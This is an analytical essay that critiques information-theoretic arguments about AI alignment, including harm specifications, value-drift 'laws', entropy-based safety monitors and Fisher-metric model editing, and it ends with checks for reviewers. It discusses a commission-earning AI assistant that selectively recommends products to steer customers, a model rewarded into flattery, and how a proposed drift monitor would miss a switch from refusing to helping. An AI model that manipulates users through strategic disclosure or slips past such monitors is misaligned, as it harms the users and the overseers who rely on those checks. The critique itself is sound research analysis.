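A factory robot provides a simple counterexample. Suppose a person is either inside or outside the robot's cell, the robot's arm is either moving or still, and the four combinations are equally likely. If someone gets hurt exactly when the arm moves with a person inside, harm has a probability of 1/4 and an entropy of 0.81 bits. The rule "harmful if a person is inside and the arm is moving" is correct in all four states, so its verdict carries all 0.81 bits, and the two sides of Young's inequality are equal.

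Harm is still external to this rule in the ordinary sense, because the arm would injure people whether or not anyone had written the rule. Real factories are more complicated, but one possible exception refutes a theorem about every specification.

A cruder rule that treats every case with a person inside as harmful would carry only 0.31 bits. So some specifications fall short, but we have to find out which ones.

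Young's proof has two steps. It first says that harm, being external, contains information that the specification lacks. It then points out that a perfect specification would determine harm completely, which contradicts the first step. But the shortfall that Young wants to prove is

H(O) − I(O;R) = H(O|R)

and H(O|R) is precisely the information about harm that the specification lacks. The first step therefore assumes the conclusion. It seems plausible only because "external" changes its meaning, from "the specification doesn't define harm" to "the specification doesn't determine harm". Young compares a specification to a map, which can't contain everything about a territory. A map can still contain everything about one question, such as which towns have a railway station.

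Young's proposed test has a similar problem, because it replaces "less than" with "less than or equal to". Mutual information can never exceed entropy, so no observation could contradict this weaker inequality. In the paper's hypothetical example of 1,000 medical cases, harm has an entropy of 0.8 bits and a system captures 0.4 bits. Such a result would show that this system was imperfect, but nothing about other systems.

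Young also suggests measuring the entropy of harm by how much people disagree, but entropy and disagreement are different quantities. Even if everyone agreed on whether each of the robot cell's four states was harmful, harm would still have an entropy of 0.81 bits.

The paper proposes the ratio I(O;R)/H(O) as a measure of safety and recommends closer scrutiny of systems that score low. Relying on this measure would be dangerous. Suppose we reverse the robot's rule, so that it labels the one harmful state safe and the three safe states harmful. Relabelling doesn't change mutual information, and we can still work out from the verdict whether a state is harmful, so the ratio is still 1. But a robot that acted only when the verdict was "safe" would now move only when someone was inside.

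### What remains of the harm argument

Young is right that "harm" is ambiguous. In one of the paper's examples, an AI system that decides which patients to treat first must choose between five with moderate injuries and one with severe injuries. People may disagree about which choice does less harm even if they agree on every medical outcome. Young measures such ambiguity with "semantic entropy", the entropy of the meanings people give a word. If a third of people take "harm" to mean physical injury, a third emotional distress and a third financial loss, its semantic entropy is 1.58 bits.

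That number doesn't show that a specification must fail. Its writer could state which meaning applies or count all three. If people can't agree on what should count, the specification has no single standard to match, and they need a way to decide between their views. Young's stronger claim, that ambiguity prevents any guarantee of alignment, is a conjecture. To support it, Young infers from H(O) > 0 that the specification must miss something, but the robot cell is a counterexample to that inference too.

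A more defensible version concerns what a system can observe. Suppose the robot has no sensor for people. When its arm is moving, harm is as likely as not given what it can observe, so any rule it applies must misjudge at least a quarter of all cases. Young's chemotherapy example is similar, because the same treatment may help one patient and needlessly hurt another. If a system can't tell the two patients apart, a more detailed rule about the treatment won't help.

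Designers also can't expect to anticipate every harmful situation in an open-ended world. Young therefore advises that AI systems should recognise when they are uncertain and act cautiously. This is sensible advice for a robot without a people sensor, and it doesn't depend on the impossibility theorem.

### Bits about human values

People make a similar mistake in informal arguments about alignment. In one online discussion, a participant argued that information about human values is easy to get, since pointing a camera at almost anything supplies some, but that it is hard to know how to use it to give an AI particular aims. Another replied that a bit is, by definition, the ability to halve a set of possibilities, so if we can't use something to narrow the search, we don't have information about values.

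The first participant answered that information sets an upper limit on what someone can do with a message. Two people with a fast connection and no common language have plenty of capacity but need a translator.

That answer is right about Shannon's measure. A letter can have high mutual information with its writer's wishes even if the recipient can't read the language. The calculation starts from a known relationship between words and wishes, which the recipient would have to learn.

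The other participant also had a good point, and later clarified that the difficulty is less in getting enough bits than in getting bits about human values. A day of video contains billions of bits, but most of them describe light and movement. Both participants could accept that a larger total wouldn't solve the problem.

An AI could also understand people's values perfectly and still pursue something else, so knowing how many bits of information it has about those values isn't enough to predict how it will use that information.

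### An adviser with different aims

To study that problem, researchers have to specify what the AI and the person each gain. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) does so with a model of Bayesian persuasion, in which an informed sender chooses what to reveal to a decision-maker. The state of the world is a string of n bits, and the person scores a point for each bit they guess correctly. The AI sees the string but scores a point for each 1 the person guesses, correct or not. The person knows the AI's policy for sending messages and responds as well as possible.

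Suppose the AI is a shopping assistant that earns a commission and sends each customer one bit, either recommending a product or not. The product suits 30% of customers, so a customer without advice should never buy and will be right 70% of the time. The assistant recommends the product to everyone it suits and to three-sevenths of the others, which is 60% of customers in total. The product suits half of these customers, so they are equally likely to be right whether or not they buy. Suppose they all buy. The other 40% correctly don't buy, so customers are still right 70% of the time overall, but 60% of them now buy, when none would have without advice.

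The recommendation carries 0.28 bits about whether the product suits the customer, yet it doesn't improve customers' decisions. An honest but fallible assistant that is right 82.5% of the time, both when the product suits the customer and when it doesn't, also supplies 0.28 bits. Customers who follow its advice raise their accuracy from 70% to 82.5%. The two assistants are equally informative by Shannon's measure, so we need a model with payoffs to explain why customers should prefer the honest one.

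Yachbes and Tardos prove that when the bits are independent, the person never gains from the AI's best policy, however many bits there are. When the bits are related, the person can gain, but the score can't exceed 3/2 of what the person would get without advice. More precisely, if the person would get R₀ bits right alone, the AI's best policy leaves them with at most

(n + R₀)/2

correct guesses. Someone who would get six out of ten right alone could therefore expect at most eight.

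The proof starts from the fact that the person and the AI can't both score on a bit that is 0, so the AI's gains limit the person's. Yachbes and Tardos then find a score that the AI can guarantee itself. The AI picks a second string at random, with the same probabilities as the true one, and tells the person that the truth is one of the two. The person can then reasonably guess 1 wherever either string has a 1. The AI's best policy must score at least as well, which limits the person's score.

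Related bits help because the AI can't exaggerate each one separately. In a six-bit example, only six strings are possible, and a person without advice guesses 3.1 bits correctly on average. One of the AI's messages narrows the possibilities to 100101 and 100110, so the person knows the first four bits for certain. Under the AI's best policy, the average rises to 3.9, an increase of about 26%. The largest possible improvement in general is therefore between 26% and 50%, but nobody yet knows the exact figure.

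The person in the model knows the AI's policy and reasons perfectly about every message, so they can always ignore bad advice and the AI can't leave them worse off. These are generous assumptions, and real users can end up worse off. If customers wrongly believed that the shopping assistant was honest, it could recommend the product to everyone, and they would be right only 30% of the time. Its recommendation would then carry no information, but it would still change what people did.

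## Alignment: entropy and geometry used as laws of value drift

Cao and Young argued that an AI system cannot fully learn what people want. Two papers from 2025 claim that the system's values then decay unless someone keeps working to preserve them. They present this as a law modelled on the second law of thermodynamics, with a formula for how much work is needed. The law has simple counterexamples, and the formula disagrees with the papers' own results by a factor of about a thousand. The formula borrows from information geometry, which does make correct predictions about language models when researchers use it to measure changes in the models' output.

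### Ethical entropy

*The Second Law of Intelligence* (Fadli, 2025) assumes that an AI system with parameters θ pursues each of n goals gᵢ with some probability p(gᵢ; θ). The paper defines the system's "ethical entropy", S, as the Shannon entropy of these probabilities, in nats.

Fadli calls this a measure of divergence from intended goals, but the definition doesn't specify which goal is intended. A system that helps its user 90% of the time and defrauds them 10% of the time has an ethical entropy of 0.32 nats, and so does a system with those percentages reversed. Fadli notes that zero entropy means perfect alignment only "if that goal is the intended one", but the theorem and the threshold both leave out this condition.

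The claimed theorem concerns systems trained by stochastic gradient descent without persistent corrective feedback. It states that their ethical entropy never falls on average:

dS/dt ≥ 0

This can't be true in general, because when all n goals are equally likely, S is at its maximum, ln n, and any change in the probabilities lowers it.

Bad training can also lower S. Suppose a model flatters its users half the time, and a developer mistakenly rewards flattery until the model does it 99% of the time. If the model's only goals are flattery and honesty, S falls from 0.69 to 0.06 nats. Fadli lists this kind of failure, where a system exploits a flawed reward, as one of the two main sources of rising entropy.

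The informal argument for the law describes a random walk, but training pushes a network's parameters in a particular direction. The argument is that far more parameter settings produce bad behaviour than good, so a noisy search should drift towards the bad ones. Nearly all settings also fail to recognise handwritten digits, yet gradient descent finds ones that succeed.

Fadli writes that the analogy with thermodynamics is "not merely metaphorical". But the physical law depends on molecular motion preserving volume in the space of possible states, which is why a gas doesn't collect in one corner of its container. Gradient descent doesn't preserve volume, and it routinely brings networks with very different starting points to similar behaviour. Di Sipio (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Training through Information Geometry and Quantum Metrics*, draws an equally speculative comparison between training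 and quantum physics, but calls it "a productive metaphor" and doesn't claim to have found a law.

### The stability threshold

Fadli describes drift as a contest between entropy production, σ, and alignment work, γ. Fadli (2025), in *Entropy-Based Measurement of Value Drift and Alignment Work in Large Language Models*, the second of the two papers, writes this as

dS/dt = σ − γ

The first paper states that a system stays aligned only if γ exceeds

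γ_crit = (λ_max/2) ln N

Here N is the number of parameters, and λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher information matrix. This eigenvalue measures how strongly the model's output responds to a small change to the parameters in the most sensitive direction. For a model with 7 billion parameters and λ_max = 1.2, the threshold is 0.6 × 22.67, or about 13.6.

The first paper also lists thresholds of 29.58 and 37.78 for two larger systems, but the formula gives 29.11 and 36.95. These errors are small compared with the problems in the formula itself.

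If drift is σ − γ, entropy stops rising when γ equals σ, so the threshold ought to be σ. The second paper estimates the part of σ that comes from training noise as

σ ≈ (η²/2) λ_max tr(Σ)

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and tr(Σ) is the total variance of the noise. Halving the learning rate cuts this drift by three-quarters, but it leaves the threshold at 13.6 because neither η nor Σ appears in it. A model that has finished training has a learning rate of zero and no drift from this source, yet it would supposedly need just as much alignment work.

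The units don't match either, because alignment work is a rate, in nats per step, but the first paper gives its threshold in nats. An eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix also depends on how we write down the parameters. If we multiply every stored parameter by ten and have the program divide by ten before using it, the model behaves exactly as before, but its largest eigenvalue falls from 1.2 to 0.012 and the threshold falls from 13.6 to 0.136.

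Fadli derives the ln N by assuming that the number of directions that matter in a network grows with the logarithm of its size, and acknowledges that this needs a more rigorous justification.

### A simulation of the equation

The "7B-parameter model" in the first paper is a numerical simulation of the drift equation with N set to 7 billion, not a language model. The paper reports that it drifted from 0.32 to 1.69 nats over 10,000 steps without alignment work, and finished at 0.00 with γ = 20.4. Because the equation requires σ to be zero or more, entropy couldn't fall on average without alignment work, so the simulation assumes the drift it is supposed to confirm.

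The simulation also undermines the stated threshold. Each step advanced it by 0.01 units of time, so 10,000 steps lasted 100 units and entropy rose by about 0.014 nats per unit. By the drift equation, any γ above 0.014, about a thousandth of the threshold, would have stopped the average rise. Fadli reports results only for γ = 0 and γ = 20.4, which don't show where between those values stability begins.

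Several other figures don't fit together:

- The starting value of 0.32 nats is a 90–10 split between two goals. Two goals allow at most 0.69 nats, and a final value of 1.69 needs at least six.
- Fadli reports a t statistic of 14.2 (ignoring its sign) for the difference between the two conditions. With 20 runs each and final values of 1.69 ± 1.08 and 0.00 ± 0.00, it should be 1.69 / (1.08/√20), or about 7.0.
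- Noise alone took entropy to 1.12 nats and reward exploitation alone took it to 0.89. Fadli suggests that the two interact because together they took it to 1.69. But the separate rises from 0.32 are 0.80 and 0.57, which add up to exactly the combined rise of 1.37.

The corrected t statistic would still be highly significant, but it compares an equation that has only an upward term with the same equation plus a larger downward term. More runs would make the result more significant without providing evidence about AI systems.

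### Five labels for a model's answers

The second paper does use real language models. Fadli trained a classifier to put each answer into one of five categories: proper help, misaligned help, proper refusal, improper refusal and irrelevance. Half of the 100 prompts came from a set of questions that invite common falsehoods, and half from a set of harmful requests. Each model answered each prompt 100 times, and its score for that prompt was the entropy of the category labels.

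Models with more safety training averaged 0.12 nats, and less aligned versions averaged 0.70. This probably reflects a real difference in how consistently they answered, but it can't show which of them answered well:

| Repeated answers to one prompt | Ethical entropy |
|---|---|
| Proper help every time | 0 |
| Misaligned help every time | 0 |
| Proper help half the time, proper refusal half the time | 0.69 |
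| All five categories equally often | 1.61 |

The third row could describe a good model facing a borderline medical question, where a careful answer and a polite refusal are both acceptable. Its score is almost the same as the average for the less aligned models. If we merged proper help and proper refusal into one category, its score would fall to zero. Fadli similarly found that using three categories instead of five lowered the scores by 0.15 to 0.22 nats.

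Classifier errors may also account for much of a low score. The classifier mislabelled 5.8% of its validation data. If it made such errors at random, a perfectly consistent model would score at least 0.22 nats, more than the average for the safety-trained models. The actual errors may not be random, since they may be rarer on clear cases or repeat on similar answers. But Fadli also reports that scrambling 10% of the labels changed the scores by less than 0.02 nats, which is hard to believe because scrambling should add more than 0.3 nats to a consistent model's score.

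### The reported drift

Fadli reports that the entropy of the less aligned models rose by 0.012 to 0.013 nats per step over 1,000 simulated interactions. At that rate it would rise by about 13 nats, but the maximum entropy for five categories is 1.61 nats. Even a model that started at zero would reach that maximum after about 124 steps. In one of the paper's case studies, a chatbot's entropy rose from 0.32 to 0.68 nats over 500 interactions, or about 0.0007 nats per step.

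In the methods section, Fadli "assumed a constant rate of entropy production", σ, for the less aligned models. The "effective alignment work" of the other models is σ minus their own drift. Since their drift was about zero, the calculation mostly returns σ. Llama 3, for example, gets 0.013 − 0.000 = 0.013.

The nearly identical results across models are also suspicious. Llama 3 had a base version without safety training. Anthropic and Google had not released base versions of Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5, so Fadli used earlier models from the same companies that already had safety training. If alignment work reduces drift, these earlier models should have drifted much less than the base Llama, but σ was 0.012 or 0.013 for all of them, including Llama.

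The two papers also contradict each other. If the first paper's threshold of 13.6 were right, alignment work of 0.013 nats per step would be about a thousand times too small. Every safety-trained model in the second paper should then have been unstable, but Fadli reports that they were stable.

Answering questions doesn't change a model's parameters, so training noise can't explain drift during a conversation. A model's behaviour can still change as a conversation gets longer, because the model responds to everything written so far. Researchers can study this change by asking the same test questions after 10, 100 and 1,000 turns and counting the bad answers.

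### Alarms, limits and a better use

Fadli proposes a monitor that collects 50 answers to each new prompt and compares their entropy with that of the previous prompt's answers. A difference of more than 0.001 nats raises an alarm and starts retraining. If all 50 answers to one prompt get the same label and one of the 50 answers to the next prompt gets a different label from the rest, entropy rises by 0.098 nats, nearly 100 times the limit. The monitor would raise alarms almost constantly on ordinary traffic, but it would raise none if a model switched from always refusing harmful requests to always helping with them.

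The second paper also suggests that regulators set a maximum entropy of 0.2 nats and a minimum alignment work of 0.01 nats per step. A model that always gave dangerous answers would meet the entropy limit, while a company whose base model never drifted would fail the work requirement because it would have no drift to counteract.

Label entropy could still help measure consistency on a single prompt. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request 90% of the time. One test would probably miss the problem, but a user who asked 20 times would have an 88% chance of getting help at least once. High entropy would be a reason to sample more answers and read them. To decide whether the model is safe, the tester would still need to know how many answers were harmful.

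A developer could detect change by measuring the KL divergence between the current labels and an approved set, which would show a switch from refusing to helping. Fadli calculates a divergence of this kind between the two groups of models, averaging 0.42 nats, but doesn't use it in the monitor. Checking models regularly after release is good advice even without a law of rising entropy.

### Entropy collapse

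A month after Fadli's first paper, *Entropy Collapse* (Truong and Truong, 2025) proposed a "universal failure mode" in which entropy falls instead of rising. It argues that intelligent systems fail because they reinforce whatever is already common faster than they generate anything new, which narrows their options until they can no longer adapt.

A model that always gives the same answer would succeed on Fadli's measure and fail on theirs. Either measure could be right, depending on the task. People want the same response every time to a request for help with a bomb, but not to a request for a short story. Entropy isn't good or bad for AI systems in general, so we couldn't use a law about whether it rises or falls to judge whether those systems are becoming safer.

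Truong and Truong assume that a system has several possible states, that feedback favours the common ones, and that the supply of new ones is bounded. They argue that strong enough feedback must then cause collapse, because its effect on entropy "grows without bound" while the effect of novelty does not. But a system with 100 states has at most 4.6 nats of entropy to lose, so the effect of feedback is bounded too.

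Bounded novelty can also be large. Suppose that half the probability is spread evenly over all 100 states at every step. Even if feedback puts the other half on a single state, the entropy is about 3.0 nats. The three assumptions therefore don't guarantee a collapse to low entropy. The outcome also depends on the amount of novelty, which would have to be measured.

The evidence for collapse comes from small simulations. Truong and Truong tested whether collapse was irreversible by raising the supply of novelty fifteenfold for 50 steps and then returning it to its old level. Entropy rose and then fell again. This shows that the effect of a temporary increase didn't last, but they didn't report what would happen if the increase were permanent or the feedback were weaker.

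The paper then applies entropy collapse to AI models trained on their own output, rigid economic institutions and loss of genetic diversity, without fitting it to data from any of them. It states that it doesn't offer full empirical tests, and it doesn't claim that every intelligent system must collapse. All three problems are real, and researchers already study them with specific models. To apply entropy collapse to an institution, an economist would first have to define the institution's "states" and say how to estimate their probabilities.

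### Predicting changes in a model's output

Fadli's threshold uses Fisher information about a network's parameters. Researchers can also apply the Fisher metric to a model's activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. For activations, unlike in the free energy principle, a theorem connects the metric to something researchers can measure.

At the final layer, a language model multiplies its activations h by a matrix W to get a score for every token, then turns the scores into probabilities p. Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, derives the metric at this layer:

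G(h) = Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W

To use it at an earlier layer, researchers need the matrix J, which describes how a small change there alters the final activations. The metric becomes JᵀGJ, which mathematicians call a pullback. If δ is a small change to the activations at the chosen layer and G now stands for the metric there, the output distribution changes by

D(p_h‖p_{h+δ}) ≈ ½ δᵀGδ

The leading error shrinks with the cube of the change, so halving δ cuts it to about an eighth.

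Suppose a model can answer only "yes" or "no", and we raise the score of "yes" by 0.2. If the two answers were equally likely, the formula gives a divergence of ½ × 0.25 × 0.2², or 0.005 nats. If "yes" already had a probability of 99%, the same increase gives a divergence of only about 0.0002 nats. The ordinary distance between activations would be the same in both cases.

Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, tested the formula on 11 models from six families, with up to 1.5 billion parameters. In 99 tests, Picozzi made small changes at three depths and compared the actual change in output with the predicted change. The ratio between the two had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224. Picozzi did not adjust any constants to improve the fit. The theorem guarantees close agreement for small enough changes, so these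 results mainly confirm that Picozzi calculated the metric correctly and kept the changes small.

The metric is useful when someone wants to change one behaviour and leave others alone. Suppose that adding 1 to either of two activations raises the score of a true answer by 1, but changing the second disturbs the output nine times as much. Raising each by 0.5 gives a predicted disturbance of 1.25 nats. Raising the first by 0.9 and the second by 0.1 raises the score by the same amount but gives a predicted disturbance of only 0.45 nats.

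Picozzi's method finds this kind of change automatically. In 30 edits to facts stored in GPT-2, it disturbed the probabilities of other tokens about a tenth as much as an ordinary edit with the same effect on the target. In another test, it learned each change from four prompts and applied it to eight new ones. In all 24 combinations of model, aim and strength, it moved the new answers in the intended direction on average, and it disturbed a set of reference texts about a third to a sixth as much as the ordinary method did.

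The predictions get worse as the changes get larger. Picozzi calculated in advance how much less disturbance the method would cause than an ordinary change. The measured reduction averaged 92% of the prediction for the smallest of three sizes of change and 76% for the largest.

Unlike Fadli's threshold, these predictions don't depend on how we represent the model's activations numerically. If we rescale the activations, the entries and eigenvalues of G change, but so does δ, and the predicted divergence stays the same.

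### Distances between prompts

In *Prompt Geometry*, Cavanagh, Hirst and colleagues (2026) applied the metric to the text a model reads. They took 200 messages that a bank's customers might send and made 50 versions of each by replacing a single token. They then tested whether different distances between two versions predicted how much the first token of the model's reply would change.

| Distance | Qwen3-0.6B | GPT-2-small |
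|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distance between the prompts | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Fisher distance, using both prompts | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Fisher distance, added up along the path between them | 0.84 | 0.91 |

The figures are rank correlations with the actual change, where 1 is a perfect ranking. The metric has to be recalculated along the path because replacing a whole token is too large a step for a local approximation.

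The best version is impractical as a forecast because it requires six calculations for each pair of prompts, including one at the new prompt, while running the new prompt gives the exact answer in one. A forecast would have to use the metric at the original message alone. On GPT-2, this version had a correlation of 0.35 with the effect of each replacement, compared with 0.06 for ordinary distance. On Qwen3, the newer model, the two measures did about equally well (0.22 and 0.21). The study supports the geometry as a description of how these two small models respond, but not yet as a way to find dangerous prompts with little computation.

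### What a distance between outputs leaves out

One of the messages was "someone stole my card can you shut it down". Replacing "you" with "Vous" changed the reply most, because it made Qwen3 answer in French. The Fisher distance correctly ranked this among the largest changes, but the model was no more likely to refuse to help the customer.

Mabrok calls distances of this kind "semantic", but they don't depend on what the tokens mean. Suppose a model starts its reply to a dangerous request with "Sorry" half the time and "Sure" half the time. Raising the share of "Sorry" to 60% or lowering it to 40% gives the same distance, 0.020 nats.

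A serious change can also produce only a small distance. If the chance of a harmful reply rises from 0.1% to 1%, the divergence is about 0.007 nats. The divergence is about three times as large for a model that used to greet people equally often with "Hello" and "Hi" and now says "Hello" 60% of the time.

The next token may not reveal the change. Two models might both begin their reply with "I", after which one offers to help with a fraud and the other declines. Researchers could compare whole replies instead, but they would still have to decide which replies were acceptable. Picozzi likewise relies on human preferences and oversight to determine what should change, and uses the geometry to make that change with as little disturbance as possible.

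## What the cases share, and checks for a reviewer

Fadli and Picozzi both used Fisher information, but only Picozzi's predictions were based on a valid theorem. The other uses of information theory also depend on whether a theorem supports the claim and its conditions hold.

| Case | Quantity borrowed | Theorem relied on | Condition that held or failed | What defenders can keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
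| People as channels | Mutual information, capacity | Coding theorem | Failed: people answer signals one at a time, without long codes | A summary of people's errors |
| Betting and attention | Mutual information | Kelly's theorem, coding theorem | Held for a gambler who reinvests; failed for a glance at a screen | Growth rates, and the idea that attention is costly |
| Movement and influence | Entropy, transfer entropy | Fano's inequality | Held, but the entropy estimates were poor; transfer entropy can't exclude unrecorded common causes | Limits for stated inputs, and evidence of predictive links |
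| One principle for all behaviour | Path entropy, free energy | Free energy's bound on surprise | Held for a stated model; many systems lack the required boundary or steady state | Specific models that make predictions |
| Layers of a neural network | Mutual information | A bound on generalisation | Compression was not necessary, and its measured size depended on the bins | Evidence of clustering |
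| Self-improvement | Mutual information | Data processing inequality | Held for closed loops; failed once new evidence entered | A limit on learning new facts about the world |
| Capability | Bits of feedback, perplexity | Entropy limit on feedback, coding theorem | Held, but neither theorem is about skill | Estimates of storage, and a measure of pretraining |
| Human feedback | Capacity | Fano's inequality | Failed: people can give many labels about the same values | A real limit when everyone shares a blind spot |
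| Value drift | Entropy, Fisher information | A claimed second law; the local formula for KL divergence | The law has counterexamples; the formula held for small changes | Measures of consistency and of small edits |

### Four different faults

Some papers never define the variable, as when Truong and Truong apply entropy collapse to institutions. More data won't help until someone defines it.

Other papers define their variables but apply a theorem whose conditions aren't met, as Cao did with Fano's inequality. The author then has to prove something about the real situation or drop the claim.

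A quantity can also be well defined but badly estimated, as with the binned measurements of compression in neural networks. A better estimator can sometimes fix this.

The remaining fault is to draw too strong a conclusion from a correct bound, as when critics use the data processing inequality to rule out self-improvement. In such cases, only the conclusion needs correcting.

One claim can have several faults. The 93% limit on predicting people's movements relied on a poor entropy estimate, and headline writers then reported the limit as an accuracy already achieved.

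### Why reviewers miss them

A mathematician will usually check the steps of a proof, and a subject expert will check whether the conclusion is plausible. Many of these faults are in the sentences that connect the proof to the conclusion by saying what the symbols stand for. Each reviewer may assume the other has checked those sentences.

Formulas may also impress people who can't assess them. In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) recruited 200 American adults with postgraduate degrees through an online job site. Each read two abstracts from published papers, one about food sharing among foragers and one about how a criminal record affects job applications. Eriksson added a sentence describing a mathematical model of "sequential effects" to one abstract, chosen at random. The equation was adapted from an unrelated paper on reaction times, and its symbols matched nothing in either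 abstract. Participants rated the quality of the research in each abstract from 0 to 100.

| Field of degree | Participants | Average gain from the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 |

The gain varied widely between people, so the average gain could plausibly be from about 2 to 8 points. Experience didn't seem to help, since the effect was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read between 10 and 100.

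This is only weak evidence about peer review. Just 12% of the participants had a PhD, and they spent about five minutes on the task. People also choose their own fields, so something other than mathematical training could explain the difference between groups. There seems to be no direct replication, and similar findings have not replicated well. *Blinded with science* (Tal and Wansink, 2014) reported that trivial graphs and formulas made advertisements more persuasive, but a 2018 replication failed. Michael et al. (2013) combined an earlier study with ten new experiments and found that adding a brain image to an article had little or no effect on whether readers agreed with it.

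The experiment provides even less evidence about reviewers of AI research, who mostly have technical degrees. On average, the equation did not raise ratings from participants with such degrees, though the data are also consistent with a gain of about 3 points.

Technical reviewers may have a different weakness. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, recall that when Lipton was a doctoral student, an experienced colleague advised adding more equations to a paper. The colleague didn't approve of the practice, but thought that even hard-to-follow equations convinced reviewers of a paper's depth.

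They call the result "mathiness", the economist Paul Romer's term for writing that mixes words and symbols as a mathematical theory does, but "leaves ample room for slippage" between the verbal claims and the formal results. Vague definitions can then hide problems in the theory, while the theory makes weak arguments in the prose look stronger.

One form of mathiness that Lipton and Steinhardt describe is the spurious theorem, which may be true but doesn't support the paper's main claim. Their best-known example is the paper that introduced Adam, a popular method for training neural networks. It included a theorem about convex problems, which have no false minima to get stuck in, but the paper was mainly about training neural networks, which is not a convex problem. Other researchers later found that the proof was wrong, yet Adam worked well in practice. Steinhardt also admits that one of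 his own papers included a theoretical discussion with little relevance to the algorithm.

They also criticise technical terms whose everyday meanings suggest things the author hasn't shown. "Ethical entropy" is a good example.

### Theories written with language models

Language models have made it much easier to write a long paper full of formulas. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, warned that many more people wrongly believed they had made a discovery with a model's help than had actually made one. It urged people to test their ideas even if they felt confident.

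Moderators at arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, are struggling with the volume of submissions. Boboris (2026) reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that the site received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier. In October it began limiting each person to two submissions a month. 闻乐 (2026) explains that rejected papers count towards the limit, and that submissions to arXiv's artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold between 2024 and 2026. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. The limit may give moderators more time for each paper, but it doesn't help them tell which papers are sound.

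SocArXiv, a similar site for social science, went further. Its director says it turned away papers on AI topics, including "theories about the future of AI", for about three months from November 2025 (Cohen, 2026). It still accepted some empirical research on AI in society.

LessWrong, where alignment researchers often publish, now requires authors to put text from language models in labelled blocks. It automatically rejects posts that score too high on an AI-text detector. The moderators' main reason is that readers take a post as its author's own testimony. If someone asks why the author is so confident of a claim, the author shouldn't have to reply that a model wrote that sentence. The EA Forum (2026) is trying automatic labels based on a detector's score, because some authors disclosed too much and others too little.

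Some LessWrong users objected that it matters more whether a model supplied the facts and arguments than whether it supplied the words. This objection is strong for mathematical theories, because an author can rewrite a false theorem by hand and get it past the detector, and because language models can write correct proofs.

LessWrong automatically rejected a post by Meewisse (2026) that attributes several failures of AI systems to "a single underlying thermodynamic law". The rejection notice mentions extensive use of language models and topics such as AI consciousness, but contains no assessment of the argument. A reader could have found a problem by asking what the entropy measures. Meewisse counts both random noise in the brain and rigid thinking as "internal entropy", but a rigid system would normally have fewer likely states, and so less entropy.

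### Eight checks

These checks work whether a person or a language model wrote the paper. Most need only a pencil.

1. Name the variables and their distribution. An author who can't do this may be using "entropy" to mean disorder in general.

2. Count the uses of the channel. A limit on one signal may not apply to a thousand, and the coding theorem may not apply to one.

3. Relabel good and bad outcomes. Swap "helpful" and "harmful", then recalculate. If the safety score stays the same, the author needs a separate argument about which outcomes people want.

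4. Compute the maximum value and the units. This catches impossible results, such as Fadli's drift figures. Bits per step, bits per label and total bits are also different quantities.

5. Find the theorem and test its conditions on a tiny example. A claim about every possible system has to hold for a system with two states, and the arithmetic often reveals a missing condition.

6. Ask for the estimator, the sample size and the null model. A null model is a case with no real effect, such as shuffled data. If the method also reports an effect there, it may be measuring its own errors.

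7. Ask whether computing limits matter. A theorem about missing information may say little about a person or model that has the information but can't use it.

8. Delete the formalism and see what prediction is lost. If nothing is lost, the mathematics is decorative and the other evidence has to support the claim.

### The checks applied to one paper

Nixon (2026), in *Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication*, asks how much a more capable agent, A, must tell a less capable one, B, so that B can act on A's intentions. Nixon groups the possible histories of observations into classes according to each agent's capacity. If A has |Q_A| classes and B has |Q_B|, the critical rate is

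R_crit = log₂|Q_A| − log₂|Q_B|

In the main simulated example, A has 781 classes and B has 289, so R_crit is about 1.43 bits per step. Nixon states that communication below this rate can't preserve A's intentions, whatever method the agents use, and applies the result to people and AI systems.

The paper defines its variables precisely, so it clearly passes part of the first check. But its classes depend on whether two histories lead to different futures when an agent of that size acts, not on what the agent can remember. B's memory has only one state, so B can't remember anything, yet Nixon treats B as knowing which of 289 classes it is in. A's 781 classes are all the histories of up to four observations, with five options each time (1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625). Identifying one takes 9.6 bits, but A's 16 memory states can hold only 4 bits.

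Counting the uses reveals a conflict within the main theorem. Its impossibility result applies to one message at a time, while another part lets the agents encode long blocks. If successive classes are independent, that part shows that any rate above the conditional entropy H(Q_A|Q_B) is enough to make errors as rare as desired. Nixon calculates this entropy as 0.29 bits per step for the same example. At 1 bit per step, the impossibility result therefore rules out success that the other part shows is achievable.

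Relabelling exposes a more serious problem for the claims about alignment. Nixon measures "intent distortion", the difference between the two agents' beliefs, actions and expected rewards. This is better than entropy alone because it includes what the agents do. But the AI is A and the person is B, so there is zero distortion when a person faithfully carries out an AI's plan to commit fraud. Nixon also describes R_crit as a minimum for human feedback, although feedback goes from the person to the AI.

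The entropies pass the check against maximum values. For example, A's classes have an entropy of 6.03 bits, below the maximum of 9.61. But the units are wrong when Nixon converts the critical rate into a minimum number of human comparisons, because the formula gives the number per step as if it were the total. At 2 bits per comparison, 1.43 bits per step means about 0.7 comparisons per step, or 72 for a task of 100 steps.

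The impossibility theorem fails a simple test with a traffic light. Suppose A can tell red from green but B can't, so R_crit is 1 bit. According to the theorem, the average distortion below this rate is at least c, the difference in A's intentions between the two colours. But if the light is green 99% of the time, A can send nothing and B can always act as if it is green, which gives an average distortion of 0.01c.

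Nixon's appendix proves a weaker version, which multiplies c by the probability of confusion. But it calculates that probability as if both colours were equally common, and the result, 0.5c, is still too high. We can conclude only that some distortion remains, and it may be very small.

R_crit can also be far too low. Suppose A has 100 classes and B has 99, and the two classes of A that B confuses each occur almost half the time. R_crit is then about 0.015 bits, but B needs nearly one bit per step to tell those two classes apart.

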